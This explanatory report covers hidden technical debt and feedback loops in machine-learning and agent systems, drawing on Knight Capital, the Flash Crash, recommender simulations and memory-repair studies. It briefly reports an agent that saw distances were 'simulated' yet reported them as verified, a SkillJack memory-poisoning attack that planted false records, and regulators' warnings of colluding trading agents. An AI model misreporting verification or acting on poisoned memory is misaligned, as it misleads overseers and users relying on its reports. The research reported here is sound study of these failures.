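- In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
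- From 27 July technicians installed the new code in stages. One of them missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders reached the router. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

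After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The router kept trading while the technology team searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the repair raised the share of orders affected from one eighth to all.

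Rolling back to the previous version is a common response to a bad release and often works. At Knight, the previous version contained the fault, which had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag.

While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The damage also reached traders with no connection to Knight's software. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some people paid more than they otherwise would have.

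Sculley and colleagues put the loss at $465 million and blame "obsolete experimental codepaths". The figure is about right, but Power Peg was code that Knight had used in its business and then retired, not an experiment.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but didn't ask whether others, such as the router, could fail in a similar way.

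The broken counter was in the router for seven years before it did any harm. Until then, an estimate of its harm based on experience would have been zero.

### Why problems in data surface late

A careful programmer could have found Knight's fault by reading the code, but a fault in a model's training data may not correspond to any faulty line of code.

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who built AI systems for uses such as healthcare, farming and wildlife conservation. It defines a "data cascade" as a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in data and grows as it moves through a project. Of the participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The slowest cascades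 took two or three years to show.

One reason for the delay is that teams measured how well a model fitted its data but had no standard way to measure the quality of the data itself. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team put it into use, patrollers said the predicted locations were wrong, and the data turned out to have never included most past attacks. Testing the model on a held-back part of the same data wouldn't have revealed this, because those attacks would be missing there too.

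Another reason is that teams trained models on cleaner data than the models later received. Some models for detecting eye disease failed when images had specks of dust, and systems for spotting traffic violations could fail if the weather moved a camera slightly. Of the participants, 54.7% had experienced a cascade of this kind. These cascades took the longest to appear because the problem didn't exist until the system was in use.

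Some faults spread because people changed data without knowing who relied on it. One robotics team lost four months of medical data after its collaborators changed how the data was organised. Good records could prevent such losses. A team working on fish farming traced a problem and saved much of a rare dataset because its field notes recorded details as small as the time of a lunch break.

The interviews are better evidence of why problems surface late than of how often they occur. Participants described their own experience, the researchers found some of them through personal contacts, and the definition of a data cascade covers anything from wasted effort to harm to patients. The 92% is therefore not the chance that an AI project will suffer a data cascade.

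### What studies of language-model software confirm

Recent research most clearly supports the warning about unstable dependencies. A company that uses a commercial language model depends on something the provider can withdraw. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and services. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days after it. In 94% of the programs, developers had written the model's name directly into the code, and about a quarter of the changes involved three or more files.

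Many of the late changes may have done no harm. Only 40% were clearly repairs to a broken product, while 45% were planned changes with no mention of a breakdown, and some of the programs probably weren't in active use. Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, with 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with 13% of moves away from an OpenAI service with a year's notice. But leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code rather than changing a name, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

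Code around a retired model can hide its failure, even though every request fails and this should be the easiest kind of fault to notice. Kim reports that about 8% of the changes that two readers confirmed as genuine involved a silent failure, in which the surrounding code caught the error and returned something that looked normal, such as an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Code meant to make failures less disruptive had turned a complete outage into wrong answers, which can take weeks to notice.

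Changing a model has subtler effects than removing it. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), warned that prompts written for other models might not work immediately because the new model followed instructions more closely. Sculley and colleagues had described ten years earlier how such an improvement can break anything that relies on the old behaviour. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that these regressions can go undetected until users complain.

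Two papers also give evidence of configuration debt, which now includes prompts. *PromptDebt* (2025) searches 93,142 Python files for comments in which developers admit to a shortcut, and finds that prompts are the main source of the shortcuts specific to language models. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes typical signs of this debt, including prompts with no owner or tests, wording that suits only one version of a model, and a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" that nobody can explain. Prompts need documentation even though they are in plain language, because a reader can't tell from the words why someone added them.

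*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with as many older machine learning projects and ordinary software projects.

| | Language-model projects | Machine learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit a shortcut | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Admitted shortcuts later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
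| First admitted shortcut in a file later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The percentages are rough because the researchers used software to find the comments. When they read 377 of them from language-model projects, they found that in 44% the developer had not admitted a shortcut. The comments do show how much these projects depend on outside suppliers. Some mark workarounds for features missing from someone else's model, and others mark code that has to wait for an update to someone else's library. But the three kinds of project look much alike, and in all of them developers almost never go back to the first shortcut in a file.

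None of these studies counts undeclared consumers or correction cascades. Comments can reveal only the shortcuts that developers know about, so they can't reveal a consumer, such as a cash forecast, that the developers have never heard of. The evidence on agents is even thinner. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) describes what 31 known kinds of debt might look like in systems of agents. Entanglement, for example, becomes a network of agents that depend on one another. The paper lists plausible problems but doesn't measure how often they happen. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026), the plan for a study of such systems, notes that nobody had yet examined admitted debt in them.

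### Is it really debt?

A borrower normally knows the amount owed and the interest rate. Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no such measure, and they warn that hidden debt "compounds silently". Many of the faults they describe also don't begin with a decision to take on debt. At Knight, leaving Power Peg on the servers in 2003 was a choice and might count as taking on debt, but breaking the counter and missing a server were mistakes.

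Knight didn't pay steady interest either. Suppose an abandoned function has a 1% chance each year of being switched on by accident, at a cost of $460 million. The expected cost is $4.6 million a year, but there is a 93% chance that seven years will pass without any cost. This is more like going without insurance than like borrowing, and a team watching for rising maintenance costs won't see the loss coming.

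The comparison with debt works better when people keep building on a faulty part. If two more systems start reading the assistant's log each month, and each needs a day's work when the engineers correct the log, the repair takes two days after one month and 24 days after a year. The repair grows the longer it is delayed, as a loan does, but it grows by a fixed two days each month and doesn't compound.

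*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) separates technical debt from a "stochastic tax", the continuing cost of using a system whose behaviour varies. Debt can raise the tax, but some of the tax remains even without debt. Faulty infrastructure and output errors differ in a similar way. Even if the company tidied every prompt and listed every consumer of the log, it would still have to deal with an occasional misread contract.

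Some critics think the word "debt" makes ordinary mistakes sound respectable. In *Article Review*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Google paper, the machine learning consultant laszlo (2022) argues that debt is a calculated risk and that several items on the list are simply errors. On this view, abandoned code is the same problem in machine learning as in any other software, and a correction cascade is a badly built combination of models. laszlo also argues that undeclared consumers aren't debt, and that most companies, though perhaps not one as big as Google, could deal with them by giving both systems to one team that keeps testing them together.

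The evidence partly supports this. Knight's router was conventional software that lacked routine safeguards, and developers on language-model projects don't admit to many more shortcuts than other developers do. If one team had run both the purchasing assistant and the cash forecast, it would probably have noticed the connection between them. But that team couldn't control the language model, which belongs to a provider that may change it or retire it with 60 days' notice.

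## What do feedback loops in recommender and trading systems show?

The purchasing assistant's error can affect the cash forecast, but the forecast doesn't change what the assistant reads. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs, so an error can return to the system that made it and grow. Agents that learn from their own records have such loops, but these agents are fairly new. Recommender systems and automated trading have had feedback loops for much longer. A recommender may take days or weeks to complete one loop, while parts of a market can do so in milliseconds.

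### Learning from its own recommendations

A recommender system for films or products, for example, learns from what people click on. But people can only click on what they see, so each new version trains partly on clicks that the previous version influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item they had not chosen before.

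On average, the simulated users could foresee about 98% of an item's value to them. Their choices also depended on the item's position in the list. An item in second place had 57% of the weight it would have had in first place, and an item in tenth place had 16%.

The researchers compared four common ways of ranking items: by overall popularity, by features that match the user's tastes, by the choices of the user's friends, and by patterns in who chose what (matrix factorisation). They added a random ranking and an ideal one based on the users' true tastes. In one version, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the system trained once, and the simulation ran for 50 more rounds. In the other, the system started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90. (The paper also mentions 1,000 rounds, but this schedule adds up to 100.)

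The researchers measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. After a single training, pairs briefly overlapped more than under the ideal ranking, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, the overlap kept growing under every method except the random one, and users didn't get correspondingly more value from their choices. Users who lost the most value compared with the ideal ranking tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their paired user's.

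Some of the gap between the two versions may come from their starting data rather than the number of trainings. The system that trained once had 50 rounds of choices that no recommendation had influenced, while the retrained one started with only ten. Still, the users' tastes were fixed throughout, so the growing overlap shows that a recommender can narrow people's choices without changing their tastes.

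The loop also distorts the tests that might reveal it. Developers often check a new recommender by how well it predicts past clicks, but an earlier recommender helped produce those clicks. Chaney and colleagues warn that such a test favours systems similar to the earlier one. As a first attempt at a remedy, they reweighted the observed choices to account for the system's influence. This increased the value users received and reduced the overlap.

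### When tastes change too

Recommendations may also change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a single user whose interest in an item changes each time the system shows it. The paper calls the process degenerate if the user's interest drifts arbitrarily far from where it began.

The simulation had 100 items, and the system showed the user five of them at each of 5,000 steps. The more interested the user was in an item, the more likely they were to click on it. For about half the items, a click raised the user's interest slightly and ignoring the item lowered it. This effect grew stronger as interest rose. If each showing moves interest up or down by 0.01, an item at an interest level of 1 gains about 0.005 per showing on average, and an item at level 3 gains about 0.009, because the user clicks on it more reliably.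 For the other half, a click lowered interest, as when someone tires of a song, so interest moved back towards neutral.

Four of the five recommenders soon showed little except the five items that reinforced themselves most. The fifth chose at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly. More accurate recommenders made interests drift faster. The fastest drift came from a recommender that always picked the items in which the user's interest could grow quickest, followed by one with perfect information about the user's current interests. Drift was slower with the two that had to learn from clicks, sometimes by trying unfamiliar items.

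Adding a little random noise to the recommender with perfect information sped up the drift, because the recommender occasionally came across items that reinforced themselves faster than the ones it was already recommending most. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

The most effective remedy was to keep adding new items and keep exploring. With five new items arriving at each step, the random recommender and the two that learned from clicks stopped the drift, but the two with inside information still drove interests to extremes. This remedy is hard to apply because it requires one new item for every item shown. A news site might manage that, but a purchasing assistant can't add suppliers that don't exist.

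### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general theory that covers any model that influences what it predicts. In its example, a bank judges a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The paper examines when repeated retraining on data the model has influenced leads to a stable point, where another round of training would leave the model unchanged.

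Their answer depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity of the data, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that points would have to move to turn one set into the other.
- The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. The loss is the number that training tries to minimise, and a sharply curved loss holds the model close to the best fit for the current data.
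- The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can pull the model a long way.

Retraining is certain to settle at a stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a model predicts how many days the company takes to pay an invoice, and the payments staff use the prediction as a guide. When it predicts 30 days, they pay after 30 days on average. For each day the prediction rises above 30, they pay ε days later. The loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², where θ is the prediction and z is the actual payment time. Its slope, θ − z, changes by one when either number changes by one, so γ and β are both 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gets the same values for this loss. The condition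 is therefore ε < 1.

The prediction that minimises this loss is the average payment time, so retraining gives

new prediction = 30 + ε × (old prediction − 30)

The table starts from a mistaken prediction of 60 days.

| Sensitivity | Start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 66 | 73.2 | 81.8 | 104.6 |
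| 1.2, but 40% of invoices unaffected | 60 | 51.6 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 35.8 |

At a sensitivity of 0.5, the error halves with each retraining. At exactly 1, the staff do whatever the model predicts, so the records always match its predictions and the error lasts indefinitely. At 1.2, the error grows with each retraining until something outside the model intervenes, such as a legal complaint from a supplier.

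In the last row, an automatic system pays 40% of the invoices on day 30 whatever the model predicts, which lowers the overall sensitivity to 0.6 × 1.2, or 0.72. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that the condition relaxes when some of the data don't respond to the model. Even a fairly small share of independent records can therefore make a growing loop settle.

In the simplest version of the model by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, interest also settles if each round multiplies it by less than one and grows without limit if each round multiplies it by more than one. The reproduction factor, g, has the same threshold, but it counts faulty records, while this multiplier measures how the size of one error changes.

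If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may or may not settle. For example, if the prediction affects only how widely payment times vary and not their average, the best prediction stays the same, however sensitive the data are. The theorem gives no guarantee for language models or many modern recommenders, because the losses of neural networks generally aren't convex.

Some loops never settle because the outcome responds too abruptly to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a traffic jam on a road, so drivers avoid it and the road stays clear. The model retrains and predicts a clear road, so everyone drives there and causes a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example where the predictions alternate forever and no stable point exists.

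### Settling in the wrong place

A model can stop changing when retrained and still be bad. In the bank's case, the high interest rate may cause enough defaults to make the prediction correct, and retraining on those defaults would show no error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every stable point is close to the model that does best on the data it causes. How close depends on how sensitive the data is to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst model available.

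Retraining can settle on the least profitable option. Suppose a shop's system chooses how prominently to display a product, θ. The display costs ½θ² and earns zθ, where z is customers' interest. Customers want what they see, so z = 0.6θ. The system treats the interest it has just measured as fixed, and the best display for a fixed interest is θ = z. Each retraining therefore cuts the display to 60% of its previous level, and the product gradually disappears. The retraining meets the condition for settling (γ and β are again 1), but any display would make more profit than none. A display of 10, for example, would earn 60 and cost 50.

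If a recommender system predicts that customers won't be interested in a product and doesn't display it, customers show no interest in it. The records then match the prediction, so nobody looking at them would see a mistake.

### Evidence from real platforms

Simulations may exaggerate these effects. In the model by Chaney and colleagues, people find items through the ranked list, apart from new ones that the system mixes in at random, whereas real people also search, ask friends or lose patience and leave. The other paper's simulation assumes that interest has no upper limit, and the drift to extremes follows largely from that assumption. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe interests directly and that a study of real users would need a good substitute measure. The model by Chaney and colleagues could also understate the harm from narrowing, because it assumes that an item's value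 doesn't depend on what else a person has seen. They expect narrowing to do more harm if people value variety.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues review field studies from 2014 to 2018 with conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues found that the films MovieLens recommended and the films its users engaged with both became less diverse over time. On Facebook, Bakshy and colleagues found that people's own choices contributed more to political echo chambers than the algorithm did. Flaxman and colleagues linked online services to greater political polarisation, but also to more exposure to the side people liked less. Three studies of online news found evidence against echo chambers.

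The MovieLens result comes closest to what the simulations predict, but it doesn't show that retraining caused the narrowing, since people may settle into habits without any recommender. To separate the two explanations, a platform would have to give some users recommendations that never learned from their clicks and compare those users with everyone else. Platforms have also changed a lot since these studies. Generated text in search indexes is a more recent feedback loop, but the clearest evidence of growth there also comes from simulations.

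The mathematics of the slow loop is therefore well understood, but evidence about the loop's size in practice is rather weak. In the fast loop of a market, every trade leaves a time-stamped record.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated the event, which became known as the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' report at length.

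The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program set the pace of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

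The rule was meant to keep the sale in proportion to the market. High volume normally suggests that plenty of people are willing to trade. But the program's own sales could raise the volume:

1. The program sold contracts, and fast automated traders bought many of them.
2. These traders didn't want to hold large positions, so they sold the contracts on, often to each other.
3. Each resale added to the volume, although no new long-term buyer had appeared.
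4. The program measured the higher volume and could sell faster.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the report's figures for the worst moments, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. Fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Total volume was therefore around 55,000 contracts. At a rate of 9%, that volume alone would have called for selling almost 5,000 more, about 25 times as many as the fast traders had added to their holdings.

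A simple model shows when this loop makes volume keep growing. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, including the first sale. If the program sells 9% of the last minute's volume, a rise in volume causes a further rise 0.09m times as large in the next minute. With m at 5, this factor is 0.45, and volume settles at 1.8 times its normal level. Volume keeps growing only if the factor exceeds one, which requires each contract to change hands more than about 11 times. If the program sold 3% of volume, the threshold would be about 33 times. The real market was less regular, but the model shows why the same selling rule could be harmless on a calm day, when most contracts quickly reach someone who wants to keep them.

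By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28, waiting buy orders in the E-mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning.

A second, faster loop then took over. Many investors use stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. In an account the SEC published, CME Group, the exchange's owner, says that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second and that stop orders for about 400 contracts caused the last 6 points of that fall in five milliseconds.

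### The five-second pause

The exchange had a circuit breaker called Stop Logic, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it was triggered when a cascade of stop orders would push the E-mini outside an allowed range of 6 points in either direction. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it did each morning.

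Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) attributes this to the pause giving traders time to submit new orders. The exchange had an interest in crediting the pause, and a single event can't show what would have happened without it, but the fall ended within seconds of the pause.

After the pause, the program that had set off the fall kept selling its remaining 40,000 or so contracts until 2:51, while the price recovered. So the pause seems to have worked by interrupting the cascade long enough for buyers to return.

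It also didn't protect other markets. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

### Disputes about the cause

A large sale doesn't normally cause a crash, so the size of this one can't be the whole explanation. Analysts disagree about how the program traded, and Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately, which would make it more passive than the official account suggests. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argue that the usual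 link between the prices of E-mini contracts and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs of unusually one-sided trading in the hours before the crash, which would make the program more of a trigger than a sole cause. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

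Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders using records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. The relationship between these traders' positions and price changes was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. On this evidence, the fast traders hadn't malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy. But their usual trading couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, since they and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 net.

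The disputes leave it uncertain how much each factor contributed to the Flash Crash, but none of the explanations requires a broken component. The selling program, the fast traders and the stop orders could each work as intended and still cause a collapse together. An engineer who tested each of them separately would have found nothing to repair, except perhaps a selling rule that ignored the price. Knight Capital's losses two years later, by contrast, came from a broken function in the firm's own router and did not require a market-wide feedback loop.

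### Traders that share a model

AI agents could make such episodes more likely if many of them react in the same way. In a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and said they might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents might respond to similar information or interact across institutions, and warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, also warned of collusion between agents (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

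Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said traders might act together because they may rely on a few models with overlapping training data. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) also reports his concern that agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than it can respond.

These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of what AI traders have done. They also combine two mechanisms, common-cause failure and feedback loops. If a hundred agents misread the same announcement and sell, that is a common-cause failure, which is plausible because Kim and colleagues found correlated errors between models. A feedback loop starts only if the falling price gives the agents another reason to sell. Using different models would help with the common cause but might do little about the loop, because the 2010 loop ran through all the participants even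 though they followed very different strategies.

### Slow loops and fast ones

| | Recommender | Flash Crash | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to go round once | Often days or weeks | A minute for the selling program, milliseconds for stop orders | One task or memory update |
| What people can see | Very little, since users still click | A collapsing price | Ordinary-looking answers |
| What slows or stops it | New items and data the system didn't influence | A pause that lets buyers return | Outside evidence and removal of wrong entries |
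| What remains | A trained model and perhaps changed habits | Completed trades | Wrong entries and their descendants |

The fast loop did its damage before anyone could have diagnosed the problem, so only an automatic safeguard could have helped. But the problem was obvious, and it was over within the hour. A slow loop leaves plenty of time to act, but people may not notice anything wrong, because each retraining changes the recommendations only slightly and the usual test evaluates the system against clicks it helped to produce.

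Agent memory can combine the speed of trading systems with the hard-to-notice errors of recommender systems. A busy assistant may update its memory hundreds of times a day, and a wrong payment deadline looks as normal as a correct one.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

The arithmetic carries over most directly. In each of these loops, an error grows if one trip round multiplies it by more than one and shrinks if the factor is less than one. A designer can lower that factor without finding the error first. The purchasing assistant's designers could take a fixed share of what it learns from contracts and suppliers' statements, which don't depend on its earlier answers. This would have the same effect as the invoices that an automatic system paid on day 30.

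How much the recommender results apply depends on what the agent is learning. A recommender's predictions change what it is trying to predict. A contract's 30-day payment term stays the same however many wrong answers the agent gives, and anyone who reads the contract can discover the mistake. But an assistant that learns when the company usually pays has the same problem as a recommender, because the payments it schedules become the records it learns from, as in the cycle that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call error reproduction. More accurate learning wouldn't help, because if the assistant has been paying on day 60, a rule to pay on day 60 would describe those records correctly.

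In Chaney and colleagues' comparison, the effect was small and soon faded when the system was trained only once, so a developer who tested only one round might have approved it. Likewise, scores in the memory experiments by Zhang and colleagues often rose before they fell. A test of a learning agent therefore has to run through many updates, with the agent's own outputs feeding back into its memory.

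Exploration is harder for an assistant than for a recommender. A recommender can show an unfamiliar film at almost no risk, but an assistant shouldn't pay a supplier on a random date to find out what happens. The assistant could explore safely by answering some questions twice, once with its memory and once with only the original documents, and flagging any answers that differ.

Circuit breakers would only partly work for an AI assistant. A company could halt its assistant automatically if, say, it postponed more than a set number of payments in an hour. This would limit the number of late payments and, like the exchange's rule, wouldn't require anyone to know the cause. The limit would have to cover every system that acts on the same memory, since a halt in one market didn't protect the others in 2010. But the E-mini recovered because traders outside the loop had their own view of what the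 shares were worth and could act on it within seconds. A shared memory has no equivalent of those traders, so unless someone corrects the 60-day entry during the pause, the assistant will read it again when work resumes.

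## How are faults in persistent components found and undone?

To repair the damage from the 60-day entry, someone has to find the entry, remove it and decide what to do about everything the assistants did while relying on it.

### Early faults and ignored evidence

People usually notice a fault when something goes wrong, which can be long after the fault was introduced. Wang and colleagues measured this gap in 95 failed agent runs. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the fault was introduced at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Human labelers had already marked the decisive mistake in each of these 88 runs. In 37 of them, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption and the marked step followed from it.

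In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 60 of the 68 (88%), either no agent mentioned it (41 runs) or an agent acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the faulty state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

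Nobody reran the agents to test what a restore would have achieved, so those figures are judgments by the language model that annotated the runs. The study also covers only failed runs. Runs in which agents use contrary evidence and recover often succeed, which excludes them from the sample, so agents in general probably ignore such evidence less than 88% of the time.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

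When an agent has long-term memory, an error may originate in a conversation from weeks earlier. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find the origin. They added logging to four memory systems and collected 160 failures. For each one, human annotators identified the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer. Such operations include extracting a fact, updating an entry and searching the memory.

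The log for one case can be tens of megabytes. MemTrace turns it into a graph that links each operation to the data it read and wrote, and a model follows these links from the original messages towards the answer. A variant removes the links and lets the model search the operations by keyword. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

| Method | Found the faulty operation | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
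| Read the log in one pass | 18.8% | 1.2 million |
| Follow the graph | 38.1% | 1.9 million |
| Search the operations | 46.3% | 0.3 million |

Even the best method was wrong more than half the time, although the researchers gave it the correct answer to the question. A company might not learn the correct answer until a supplier complains. The results also depended on the type of memory. Searching found the fault in 87.5% of cases with a plain document-retrieval system, but in only 35% with EverMemOS, which extracts and reranks memories.

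Imperfect tracing can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used it to choose which prompts to rewrite in the memory system Mem0, and its score rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote prompts without tracing, the score fell to 44.7%, so repairing the wrong part can be worse than leaving the fault in place.

MemDoctor, a method from Jiang and colleagues, traces faults without needing the correct answer. The model works backwards, checking first the entries it used, then entries the search missed, then earlier versions of entries, and finally the original conversation. But the method relies on the model to flag its own answer as possibly wrong, and it often failed to do so.

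### What the payment error leaves behind

Suppose an assistant misreads the contract on 1 March and saves "payment due in 60 days" to the shared memory. On 15 May the supplier complains, and an engineer finds the entry. In the meantime, 12 tasks have read it:

- Six answered buyers' questions.
- Two wrote descendant records: the supplier overview, and a rule to pay this supplier on day 60.
- Four scheduled invoices for payment on day 60. Two of these payments have gone out, 30 days late, and two are still waiting.

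Over the same period, the assistants have saved 900 correct entries about other matters. The table compares three repairs.

| | Delete the entry | Roll back the memory to 28 February | Redo the affected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original entry | Gone | Gone | Replaced with "30 days" |
| Overview and payment rule | Still wrong | Gone | Rewritten |
| Answers to six buyers | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
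| Two waiting payments | Still scheduled for day 60 | Still scheduled for day 60 | Brought forward |
| Two late payments | Still late | Still late | Still late, but identified |
| 900 correct entries | Kept | Lost | Kept |

Deleting a faulty entry is the easiest repair, but an overview or rule derived from it can bring the error back. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this a persistent descendant failure. It cites an experiment called SkillJack, in which attackers planted false records that an agent turned into saved skills. After the original records were deleted, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through these skills still succeeded. An open chat can also restore a deleted entry, which is one reason repairing only the memory left almost a third of the effect in the dialogues by Xiao and colleagues.

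Deleting a faulty memory entry can also remove information the agent needs. *StateWise* (2026) changed one important memory entry in each of 150 cases. Agents scored 80.7% on outcomes when the entry was correct and 45.3% when it was missing, which was only modestly better than when it was corrupted. The purchasing assistant could look up a deleted payment term in the contract, but if a supplier had agreed the term by phone, the memory might have been the only record of it.

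Some systems mark an entry as revoked instead of deleting it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that none enforced revocation in every case. Ordinary searches returned revoked facts, and agents acted on them even when prompted not to. Querying the memory again didn't provide an independent check. A filter between the memory and the agent reduced the problem by withholding facts it could identify as revoked or in conflict with their replacements.

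### The price of rolling back

Rollback removes descendants from the memory without anyone tracing them. *ChronoMem* (2026) makes this possible by saving a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. But rollback also removes everything the assistants have correctly learned since the snapshot. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether restoring a full snapshot could undo one change while keeping a later one. It failed all 300 times, which was inevitable because a snapshot never contains changes made after it. Restoring only the parts that the faulty change had affected worked better, provided their earlier state was known.

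Selective repairs can also lose good entries. In *MemSecBench* (2026), agents removed the harmful memory in about 86% of cases, but removed it and kept the good memories in only 56.1%.

The company also needs a snapshot from before the fault. If it keeps snapshots for 30 days and finds the faulty entry after 75 days, every snapshot it still has contains the error. A long detection delay can therefore prevent a repair as well as increase the harm.

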